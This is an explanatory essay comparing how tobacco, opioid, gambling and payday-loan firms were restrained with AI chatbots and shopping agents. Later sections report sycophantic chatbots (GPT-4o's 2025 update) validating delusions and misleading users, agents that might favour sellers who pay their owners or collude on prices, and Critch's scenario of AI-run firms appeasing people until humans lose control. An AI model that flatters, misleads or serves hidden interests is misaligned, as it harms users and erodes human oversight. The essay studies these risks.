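Governments can also limit how much of a harmful product a firm sells to one person. In 2019 Britain cut the maximum stake on betting-shop terminals from £100 to £2, according to *Betting and gaming duties* (2025), a guide by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster. Online slots had no legal stake limit until April 2025, when the government capped stakes at £5 a spin. A £2 limit for adults under 25 followed in May.

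Operators' revenue from online slots was still 12 per cent higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier, at £773 million, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026). Revenue per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82 and sessions longer than an hour fell by 12 per cent, but customers played 18 per cent more sessions. These session figures are less reliable than those for revenue and spins, because some operators had changed how they measured sessions. Customers lost about 3.1p per spin on average, slightly more than the year before, so most spins must already have been well below the limit.

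The limit matters to the few people who used to stake more than £5 a spin, and these averages cannot show whether they now lose less. British rules make each spin last at least 2.5 seconds, which allows up to 1,440 spins an hour. If the operator keeps 4.2 per cent of stakes, as the operators in Forrest and McHale's data did on online gaming, someone staking £5 a spin at that rate still loses about £300 an hour on average. The Gambling Commission expects the first results of an official evaluation by the end of 2026.

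Prescription controls had a larger effect, at least where they came early. The best evidence is Alpert and colleagues' estimate that triplicate forms would have cut overdose deaths in other states by 34 per cent. Most states tightened their rules only after many people were addicted. In 2010 and 2011 Florida required pain clinics to register and stopped most doctors from selling opioids from their offices. Deaths involving oxycodone fell by 52 per cent between 2010 and 2012, and overdose deaths overall fell by 17 per cent. Purdue introduced its harder-to-crush pill in the same period, so the new rules were probably not the only cause.

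Across the country, opioid prescriptions fell from 81 per 100 people in 2012 to 43 in 2020, but overdose deaths kept rising because heroin and then fentanyl replaced the pills. Limiting supply protects people who are not yet addicted much better than it protects people who already are.

### Taxes

Cigarette taxes also work best on people who are not yet addicted. Price elasticity is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 per cent. *Why increasing tobacco prices matters* (Bayly and Scollo, 2019) reports an average elasticity of about −0.4 for adults in rich countries and −0.44 across 98 countries between 2008 and 2022. When prices rise, about half of the fall in sales occurs because fewer people smoke, and half because the remaining smokers buy less.

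*The relationship between the price and demand of alcohol, tobacco, unhealthy food* (Burton, Sharpe and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 10 per cent price rise reduces tobacco demand by a median of 5.4 per cent. This figure is higher because it includes cigars and hand-rolled tobacco, whose buyers respond more strongly to price.

Teenagers respond much more than adults to cigarette prices. Bayly and Scollo cite a review that put the average price elasticity at −1.43 for teenagers, −0.76 for young adults and −0.32 for older adults. A 16-year-old may give little thought to getting cancer at 60 but will notice today's price. In effect, a tax restores the first of the five steps from harm to lost revenue, because it makes customers pay for some of the harm when they buy. It also reduces the number of new smokers, whom cigarette companies need to replace the ones they lose.

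A tax and a company's own price rise have the same effect on smokers but opposite effects on profit. The manufacturer in the earlier example increased its profit by about 44 per cent by adding 60 cents to a $6 pack. If the government adds the same 60 cents as a tax, the manufacturer's profit falls by 4 per cent. Most governments let companies keep this money. The University of Cape Town's *Economics for Health Cigarette Tax Scorecard* (2025) found that cigarette prices rose in every region in 2024, mainly because companies raised them.

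Cigarette companies object that the tax takes a larger share of poor people's incomes (Paraje, Jha and colleagues, 2023, *Taxation of tobacco, alcohol, and sugar-sweetened beverages*). This is true of poor smokers who keep smoking. But Burton and colleagues found that poorer people generally cut back more when prices rise, so they also gain more in health.

In April 2026 Britain raised its tax on online gaming from 21 to 40 per cent of operators' takings, and a new 25 per cent rate for most online betting will apply from April 2027. The UK government's *Gambling duty changes* (2025) gives the aims as raising over £1 billion a year and discouraging companies from pushing customers towards more harmful products. An operator used to keep 79p of each pound that a slots player lost, and now keeps 60p. This makes slots less attractive to operators than betting, but a customer in trouble is still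 worth as much to them as anyone else who loses the same amount.

Nobody knows yet whether the tax will reduce harm. Burton and colleagues looked for systematic reviews of gambling taxes and found none. Operators may offer worse odds to recover the money, and people who do not cut back will then lose more. The government accepts that some gamblers may move to illegal sites.

### Bans on smoking and selling

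*A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions* (Akter, 2023) compared tobacco policies using 476 studies and found that smoking bans, publicity campaigns and tax rises all reduced the share of people who smoke. Bans in workplaces, restaurants and bars owe much to research on the health effects of secondhand smoke. Many of the people exposed to it had never bought a cigarette, so they could not hurt a tobacco company by refusing to buy. But they could vote, and the laws that protected them also helped smokers to quit.

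On 29 April 2026 Britain went further and made it illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born after 2008, according to the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026). The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, when the oldest people it covers turn 18. Existing smokers can still buy cigarettes, so companies' profits will fall only gradually, as fewer new customers replace the smokers who quit or die.

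Such laws are easy to reverse before they take effect. New Zealand passed a similar ban in December 2022, but a new government repealed it before it began, according to the University of Bath's *Tobacco control researchers welcome the landmark Tobacco and Vapes Act*. The Maldives also has a ban. No such ban has run long enough to show how many young people will buy cigarettes illegally.

### Making firms pay afterwards

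For four decades American smokers sued cigarette companies and almost always lost, usually because the companies' lawyers argued that the plaintiffs had chosen to smoke. In the 1990s state governments sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers, so the companies could no longer argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. In November 1998 the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop using billboards and cartoons in advertising, and to close the industry's research council and its lobbying body, the Tobacco Institute.

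The companies immediately raised their prices by about 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid for much of the settlement. The price rise probably reduced smoking more than the advertising rules did. The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales, because the states receive less money when the companies sell fewer cigarettes.

The federal government's case, *United States v. Philip Morris*, cost the companies much less. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had conspired for fifty years to deceive the public about smoking and addiction. She banned words such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. But an appeals court had already ruled that the government could not take $280 billion of their past profits. The companies contested the wording of the corrections and did not begin publishing them until November 2017.

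Lawsuits and prosecutions did put Purdue out of business. In April 2026 a federal judge sentenced the company for crimes that included paying doctors to prescribe its drugs. The penalties came to $8.3 billion, but the government had agreed to collect only $225 million if Purdue settled thousands of other lawsuits (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*). Knoa Pharma, a nonprofit that will focus on treating opioid addiction, replaced Purdue when it ceased operations on 1 May (Knauth, 2026, *Purdue Pharma dissolves in bankruptcy, names board of nonprofit successor*).

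The Sackler family will pay up to $7 billion over 15 years. Family members received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018, and say that nearly half went to taxes. They may therefore pay back more than they kept from those years, although they have had years to invest the money. Individual victims who can prove that they took Purdue's drugs can expect between $8,000 and $16,000. Prosecutors charged no owner or employee in this case.

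McKinsey agreed in 2021 to pay US states $573 million for its work with opioid makers. In December 2024 it agreed to pay another $650 million to settle a federal investigation, and prosecutors will drop the criminal charge if it keeps to the terms for five years. Martin Elling, the partner who had written to a colleague about "eliminating" documents, pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and received a six-month prison sentence in 2025.

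Former customers can badly damage a firm by claiming compensation, as happened to Wonga, Britain's best-known payday lender. In 2014 it wrote off £220 million of debt for 330,000 people after admitting that it had lent to people who could not afford to repay. Others then claimed compensation for loans they should never have received. Wonga collapsed in August 2018 and blamed a "significant" rise in claims, according to The Independent's *Wonga customers to get just 4.3% of compensation for missold payday loans*. The price cap had already made its loans less profitable, so the claims were probably not the only cause.

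The prospect of a lawsuit in ten years' time does little to restrain people who expect to take their money out before then. The Sacklers had taken billions out of Purdue before it went bankrupt, and any Wonga manager who had left with a bonus kept it. The interactive investor article *Mis-sold Wonga customers will only get 4.3p back for every £1* reports that Wonga's administrators accepted claims worth £535.6 million and paid out £23.1 million.

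### What people did besides buying

In these cases people changed firms' behaviour mostly in roles other than as buyers. Voters supported caps and elected governments that passed bans. Litigants forced companies to pay and to hand over internal documents. Jurors could impose enormous losses, as in 2000, when a Florida jury ordered cigarette companies to pay $145 billion to sick smokers. The state's Supreme Court later threw out the award but let the smokers sue individually using the jury's findings, and thousands did. Researchers supplied the evidence that voters, litigants and jurors used.

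Some of these roles gave people leverage even though they had no spending to withdraw. A juror's verdict carries the same weight whatever the juror's wealth. Wonga's claimants mattered because of loans they had already taken out, whether or not they would borrow again. The oldest people covered by Britain's tobacco ban were 15 when voters elected the government that had promised it. They were too young to buy cigarettes legally or to vote, so they depended entirely on other people.

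But these roles still depended indirectly on people's economic importance. A cigarette tax works only because smokers spend money. The states sued partly because treating sick smokers was expensive, and suing would have achieved little if the companies had not collected billions of dollars from smokers to pay with. Courts, regulators and public research also cost money, which governments raise largely by taxing what people earn and spend.

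Research is the clearest example. Britain's taxpayer-funded Medical Research Council paid for Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's 1950 study linking smoking to lung cancer. Since April 2025 British gambling firms have had to pay a levy, set at 1.1 per cent of revenue for online operators. It raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, and a fifth of the money goes to research. The operators do not choose the researchers, which is an improvement on the voluntary payments the levy replaced, but the research budget still depends on how much gamblers lose.

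### Using the revenue to resist

Firms also use their customers' money to oppose regulation. While the British parliament considered the tobacco ban in 2023 and 2024, cigarette companies lobbied its members, threatened the government with legal action and proposed raising the minimum age instead, according to the University of Bath. In 2012 they funded misleading research against plain cigarette packets. Philip Morris International has secretly paid university academics, and British American Tobacco sued the Danish health ministry over packaging rules in 2021. A company that sells more cigarettes can spend more on such efforts, while the smokers who would benefit from a new law each have little reason to pay for a campaign.

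Governments that rely on tax revenue from a harmful product may not need much persuading to allow its sale. When New Zealand's new government announced in 2023 that it would repeal the country's tobacco ban, the finance minister said the extra cigarette tax would help pay for tax cuts.

China's government owns the China National Tobacco Corporation (China Tobacco), which sells at least 97 per cent of the country's cigarettes. The company paid the state a record $226 billion in profits and taxes in 2025, or 7.3 per cent of central government revenue, according to The Examination's *We figured out the deadliest company in the world* (2026). By comparison, British gambling duties bring in about £4 billion, or 0.3 per cent of all receipts. China Tobacco effectively regulates itself through the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration. It has defeated plans to ban smoking in public places, obstructed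 tax rises and promoted discredited health claims for "low-tar" cigarettes.

The Examination estimates that China Tobacco's products caused at least 57 million deaths between 1990 and 2023. Some researchers think the underlying figures are too high because they may include deaths caused by air pollution and coal dust. The state received about $116,000 in 2025 for each death its company's cigarettes caused, assuming the estimated average of 2 million tobacco deaths a year in China. As in the comparison with Altria's profits, most of those deaths came from cigarettes people smoked in earlier decades.

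Revenue alone does not explain why China resists tobacco taxes. Bayly and Scollo give a price elasticity of −0.51 for the Western Pacific, which includes China. At that elasticity, a 10 per cent price rise would cut sales by about 5 per cent and raise total spending on cigarettes by about 4 per cent, so the state could earn more while fewer people smoked. Perhaps the resistance comes from the farmers, factories and local officials who depend on the number of cigarettes sold. China's leaders could overrule them more easily than most governments could overrule a private industry, but according to The Examination, they are unlikely to risk the revenue while the economy is weak.

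The table compares the four industries, using the United States for cigarettes and opioids and Britain for gambling and payday loans.

| Industry | Step that failed | What the firms did | What changed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Customers noticed the harm decades late and then struggled to quit | Denied the danger, sold "light" brands and recruited young smokers | Taxes, smoke-free laws, public education and lawsuits by states | 48 years from the cancer studies of 1950 to the 1998 settlement |
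| Prescription opioids | Doctors chose the drug and insurers paid most of the price | Played down addiction and courted the heaviest prescribers | Prescription controls, prosecutions and lawsuits | 22 years from OxyContin's launch until Purdue stopped promoting opioids to doctors in 2018 |
| Gambling | Customers who lost control brought in more money | Rewarded heavy losers and restricted winners | Fines and stricter licence rules, then stake limits and taxes, whose effect on harm is still unclear | About 18 years from the start of Britain's current gambling law in 2007 to the online stake limits |
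| Payday loans | Customers could rarely find a lender that harmed them less | Charged high fees and relied on repeat borrowing | A price cap, checks on borrowers and compensation claims | About 7 years from Wonga's launch in 2007 to the cap |

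## AI products sold to people, and AI agents that buy for them

Companies that sell AI chatbots to the public need human customers too. By late 2025, about 800 million people used OpenAI's ChatGPT every week, and OpenAI needed more of them to return and pay to justify its $500 billion valuation. Users choose the chatbot themselves and can switch to a rival, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, within minutes. Their threat to leave should therefore be stronger than that of smokers or payday borrowers.

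### The flattering update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the AI model that then ran ChatGPT, much more sycophantic.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them (for correctness or safety, for example), and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

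OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that users preferred the flattering version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that this version felt off, but OpenAI released it on 25 April.

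A test like this can easily miss serious harm to a few people. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version, and flattery brings an extra 1 per cent of them back each day, a gain of 1,000 daily users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in this test. Even if flattery made all 70 of them worse and they all left, the test would still show a gain of at least 930 daily users. If they came back more often instead, the measured gain would be larger.

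Outside the test, OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and it began restoring an earlier version the next day. Few users could have cancelled their subscriptions by then, so the pressure came mainly from complaints, which Hirschman called voice, though OpenAI's managers may have feared that customers would leave, which he called exit. The episode is good evidence that customers can make an AI company change a product quickly.

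But they had complained about flattery that was obvious and annoying. OpenAI went back to its late-March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too "sycophant-y". The company did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some of the people affected used ChatGPT for many hours every day. Somebody who believes a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe is unlikely to complain about it. The first of the five steps from harm to lost revenue, noticing the harm in time, therefore failed for the people who most needed it.

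### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford found that the model was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. A few weeks after the release, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his own life, sued OpenAI. No court had forced OpenAI to make these changes, so they are some evidence of restraint, although the company may have expected lawsuits.

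Many users were unhappy when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. They said GPT-5 was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That month OpenAI also brought back a warmer tone because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Needing customers pushed the company back towards a trait that had been risky for some of them. However, OpenAI kept its new safeguards, and a chatbot can be friendly without validating a user's delusions.

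OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite the protests. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes users still campaigning for it eight months later. One proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so people could run GPT-4o without the company. Presumably too few people felt this strongly for their departure to cost OpenAI much.

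At least part of the campaign may have come from people's dislike of losing a product they were used to, rather than from a demand for flattery. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports similar distress over a much later model, whose fans thought its replacement was inferior.

### Whether users reward answers that harm them

Experiments can test this better, because researchers can vary how much a chatbot flatters people while keeping everything else the same. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who met the agreeable version were 10 per cent less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising. They also rated its answers 9 per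 cent higher for quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

This comparison probably overstates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative chatbot treated people's behaviour as morally unacceptable. Some of the harm also falls on people who were not using the chatbot, such as the friend who never gets an apology.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. They asked 500 people to try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. The agreeable one received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful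 advice.

In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, those who used the agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but they did not spend less time with other people. This harm is small, and a company could find customers for a less agreeable chatbot, since nearly half of the people in the choice experiment preferred one. But a company that has to pick a single style for everybody would lose the fewest people by picking the agreeable one.

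There also seems to be a limit to how much a firm gains from making its AI flatter users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one OpenAI model different instructions and measured its accuracy when a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Accuracy was 81.9 per cent for a version told to put accuracy first, 59.6 per cent for the model without special instructions, and 8.7 per cent for the most flattering version. About 400 other people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the versions. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, but did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the model without special instructions.

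Only about 50 people used each version of the chatbot in each study, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. Their results suggest that a company has little to gain from making an already agreeable chatbot more flattering, but may lose users' approval by making it franker.

### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

The largest study of this question, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

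They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe for each kind of risk. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

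Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development.

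To find out whether users approved, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

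This closely fits the first step. Users seem to rate a chatbot lower when they realise it has misled them, and higher when they don't. The evidence for the lower ratings is partly circular, because Sharma and colleagues often relied on users' expressions of regret to identify the cases where users realised they had been misled. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

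High ratings need not make the next model worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to draw such behaviour from Claude. Picking the answers it scored highest did little to raise or lower the rate of harmful answers. Anthropic had trained it to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a company can weaken the link between what users like and what it trains its models to do.

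Researchers at OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely people may simply use it more. A gambling company earns more from its heaviest users, but a chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee earns no more from them and has to pay for the extra computing. It still wants people to form a daily habit, because they are then less likely to cancel, and advertising would give it a reason to want longer conversations.

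### Lawsuits over chatbot harms

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change the product.

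OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer. The company pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. Florida had sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and the company also faced dozens of private suits.

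No court has decided whether the eight states' allegations are true. If they are, OpenAI's need for users was a motive for the harm, just as the need for smokers was for cigarette companies. If the cases reach trial, OpenAI's internal documents may help show whether the allegations are true.

Lawsuits could cost a company enough to influence its managers whatever its customers do. When a family cancels a subscription after a death, a chatbot company loses a small monthly fee. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety shortly before the states sued OpenAI, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

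### Agents that read, compare and cancel

AI may also make it easier for customers to punish other firms. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as searching shops, reading a contract or cancelling a subscription.

Page (2026), in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, argues that firms exploit customers' limited time, knowledge and attention, and that AI will help people search, understand what they buy, and defend themselves when something goes wrong. He cites a study that tracked 48,154 visitors to 90 software companies and found that only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least a second, though an AI agent could read every agreement. He also describes a writer who could not cancel a newspaper subscription online and kept paying until a thief stole his credit card.

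If Einav and colleagues are right that inattention and hassle roughly double subscription revenue, AI agents that promptly cancelled unwanted subscriptions could cut that revenue by about half. But the estimate comes from how subscribers behaved when their payment cards were replaced, not from a trial of agents.

Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, expects AI agents to change what firms compete on. In notes that the economist Tyler Cowen published in October 2026, he asked how markets would look if everybody spent at least ten hours researching each purchase (Cowen (2026), in *The economics of agents*). Making a better product would be more profitable, and reliable information about quality would be more valuable.

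Collison also points out that people who forget to cancel now subsidise those who remember. If every guest in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example had an agent that avoided the extras, the hotel would have to charge about $100 for the room instead of $80, so guests who had always avoided the extras would pay more.

Agents would help most where the problem is hassle or confusion. A payday borrower's agent could add up the likely fees on nine loans in a row and look for a cheaper lender. But an agent in 1940 could not have warned smokers about harms that had not yet been researched, and today's agents cannot remove a smoker's craving for nicotine. Agents could also harm third parties, for example if a New York driver with a polluting car asked one to find the garage most likely to pass it on an emissions test.

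### Whose side the agent is on

Collison acknowledges that his argument depends on agents being on the consumer's side. He suspects that this will be the winning strategy for the companies that supply them, but those companies may also earn money from sellers.

Suppose an agent is choosing between two coffee machines for a shopper. The first is worth $30 more to the shopper than its price, and its maker pays the agent's owner a $2 commission. The second is worth $20 more than its price, and its maker pays a $10 commission. If the agent recommends the second machine, the agent's owner earns $8 more and the shopper is $10 worse off than with the first. The shopper is still $20 better off than with no machine, so has no reason to complain.

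*AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, Candelon and Andres, 2026) describes why shoppers would struggle to notice if an AI agent favored sellers who paid. Somebody who searches Amazon can see which results are sponsored and scroll past them. An agent returns a short list, and the shopper cannot see which products it left out or whether a seller paid for a place. The shopper is in much the same position as a patient whose doctor accepts meals from a drug company.

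Shops may also try to keep independent agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user, and won an order blocking it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court threw out that order, reasoning that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", but the case continues. If shops win the right to exclude such agents, people may have to rely on the shops' own agents.

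Even a loyal AI agent may not notice that other shoppers are offered lower prices if it sees only the prices offered to one person. In December 2025, two consumer groups reported on a test in which 437 volunteers checked the prices of the same groceries on Instacart, a delivery company. At one supermarket in Washington, a dozen eggs cost some shoppers $3.99 and others $4.79. Instacart described these as limited, randomised price tests and ended them within two weeks of the report.

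Sellers will have agents too. Cowen expects some sellers' agents to collude on prices, perhaps without the sellers intending it and in ways the law can't easily stop. He adds that collusion tends to break down, so prices might rise for a while and then suddenly fall.

Competition between agents could solve part of the problem, since a shopper could ask a second agent to check the first one's choice at little cost. This would work best if the second agent's owner took no money from the same sellers. Otherwise both agents could recommend the same coffee machine because its seller paid their owners, and the shopper would mistake their agreement for a sign of quality.

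## The argument that AI firms could stop needing human customers

Several writers have described how AI-run firms could come to trade mostly with each other, until they had little use for human customers. An AI agent that picks a coffee machine for somebody is a different case, because it still spends that person's money on something the person wants.

### A battery company without drivers

In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to football practice.

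The company then replaces these people one by one, because each replacement raises its profits. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots make them, another algorithm runs the business, and an automated investment fund owns it. Eventually the company makes batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If every company did the same, the economy could keep building mines, factories and robots even though nobody wanted the result.

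Alexander himself raises the main difficulty with this story. The first companies must have sold to people, because there was nobody else to sell to. Later companies sold to those companies, and so on. So every company should ultimately serve human demand, unless a group of firms sell only to each other. He imagines one company that makes mining robots from steel and another that uses the robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, both can keep growing even if nobody else wants steel or robots.

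A loop like this also has to produce more than it uses up. If a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 50 tonnes before it wears out, its output is enough for five new robots. If it produces only 8 tonnes, the two companies won't have enough steel to replace their robots. They would also need electricity, land and spare parts, and as long as they bought any of these from people, they would need something people would accept in return.

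Alexander thinks a loop could form only by accident, because people have no reason to pay for one. He mentions two pricing algorithms that accidentally drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million, but raising a price is much easier than running a steel industry.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes how AI firms could stop needing human customers without any accident. AI and robots can work as people do, but their owners can also save the income from that work and invest it in more AI and robots. Automation reaches "breakaway" when this saving and investment keeps it going. For example, if the owners of automated firms spent a tenth of their profits on themselves and reinvested the rest, most of that money would go to other firms for machines and buildings, even if the owners meant to spend it all on themselves one day.

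Alexander doubted that the future would look like his story. He expected superintelligent AI to change the world before anyone had time to build a whole economy around it.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch credits Alexander with the term "ascended economy" and explains how competition might produce one. In his story, software that advises managers works so well that they let it direct their staff, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies can make deals with each other fastest, so firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade among themselves. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs no outside supplies.

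At first people do well, because the web sells them plenty of goods at very low prices. The low prices also make the companies hard to sue, since the main test in American competition law is whether consumers are better off. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are a threat, nobody can stop them, because people depend on them too much and the companies defend their factories too well. The companies then no longer need to appease humans, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

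To appease people, Critch's companies have to keep them as customers and also avoid giving voters, courts and governments a reason to shut the companies down. A firm that feared what people could do might therefore treat them carefully even if it sold them nothing. Having millions of customers might not be enough to make a firm treat them carefully.

Critch tells the story three times with different details. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers, and in another, the banks keep up with the automated firms. The story ends the same way each time because competition rewards whoever automates next. He concludes that fixing one company or one AI system might not be enough to prevent that ending.

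In 2024 Critch divided industries into a machine economy and a human economy. The machine economy contains what machines need to build and maintain more machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves people but not machines, and includes health care, farming, education and entertainment. He estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that humanity would gradually hand the Earth over to AI and die out as a result. This figure is a personal judgement, and few of the steps in his story have a track record on which to base an estimate.

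Critch expected between 1 and 10 per cent of people to go along with this willingly. He compared some of them to tobacco companies, which got rich by making other people sick. Tobacco companies show that people will harm others for money, but they are a poor example of the machine economy because, like casinos, they sell to people. A country could keep every industry in Critch's human economy and still have firms that ruin their customers, which is presumably why he asked for more businesses that grow by helping people rather than hurting them.

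### Wages, spending and the incomes of customers

Kulveit and colleagues make the argument in more general terms. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP is paid to workers. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas are paid to supply it, and most customers can pay for it because they have jobs too. If AI does those jobs more cheaply, companies will stop paying people to do them. Unless people get money some other way, they will buy less, and companies will have less reason to produce what people want.

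*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses an economic model to show why companies that need customers may not stop before this point. Suppose ten firms sell to the same workers. Replacing one worker with AI saves a firm $30,000 a year, but the worker then has less to spend, which costs the ten firms a combined $40,000 in profit. The firm that replaced the worker bears only $4,000 of this loss, so it gains $26,000. If all ten firms do the same, each ends up $10,000 worse off, but each still has a reason to go ahead even if it foresees this result.

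The simplest version of the model leaves out what the firms' owners do with their extra income, which could replace some of the lost spending. But it illustrates how a whole industry can need people to have money while no single firm has much reason to make sure they do.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive government payments, but AI systems control a growing share of resources. The economy grows quickly, and more and more of the growth goes into things that don't benefit people, such as computing infrastructure. In the more extreme one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and firms neglect the supply chains that only humans depend on.

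The early stages may not feel like a loss. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows extremely fast while people lose control of it. The paper predicts this unless people can check what AI systems do and someone is liable when those systems cause harm.

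Kulveit and colleagues accept that human demand sustains even human trafficking today. They argue only that an economy that relied on people would eventually collapse if it failed to meet their basic needs. *Full-Stack Alignment* similarly calls people's importance to companies a "brake".

The history of cigarettes is compatible with this argument. Tobacco killed millions of Americans without leaving the country short of workers or customers, because most smokers died after decades of working and spending. An economy's need for people may therefore protect the population from starvation but do little to protect any particular smoker. If AI removed that need, people would lose protection against disasters much larger than the harm cigarette companies did.

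### Whether shareholders would allow it

In the comments on Critch's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake if its AI was doing what the shareholders wanted. He argued that competition might force companies to invest heavily, but it wouldn't determine what people did with the proceeds. He added that if food and oxygen were running out, an AI that served its shareholders should work as hard to secure those as it did to build factories.

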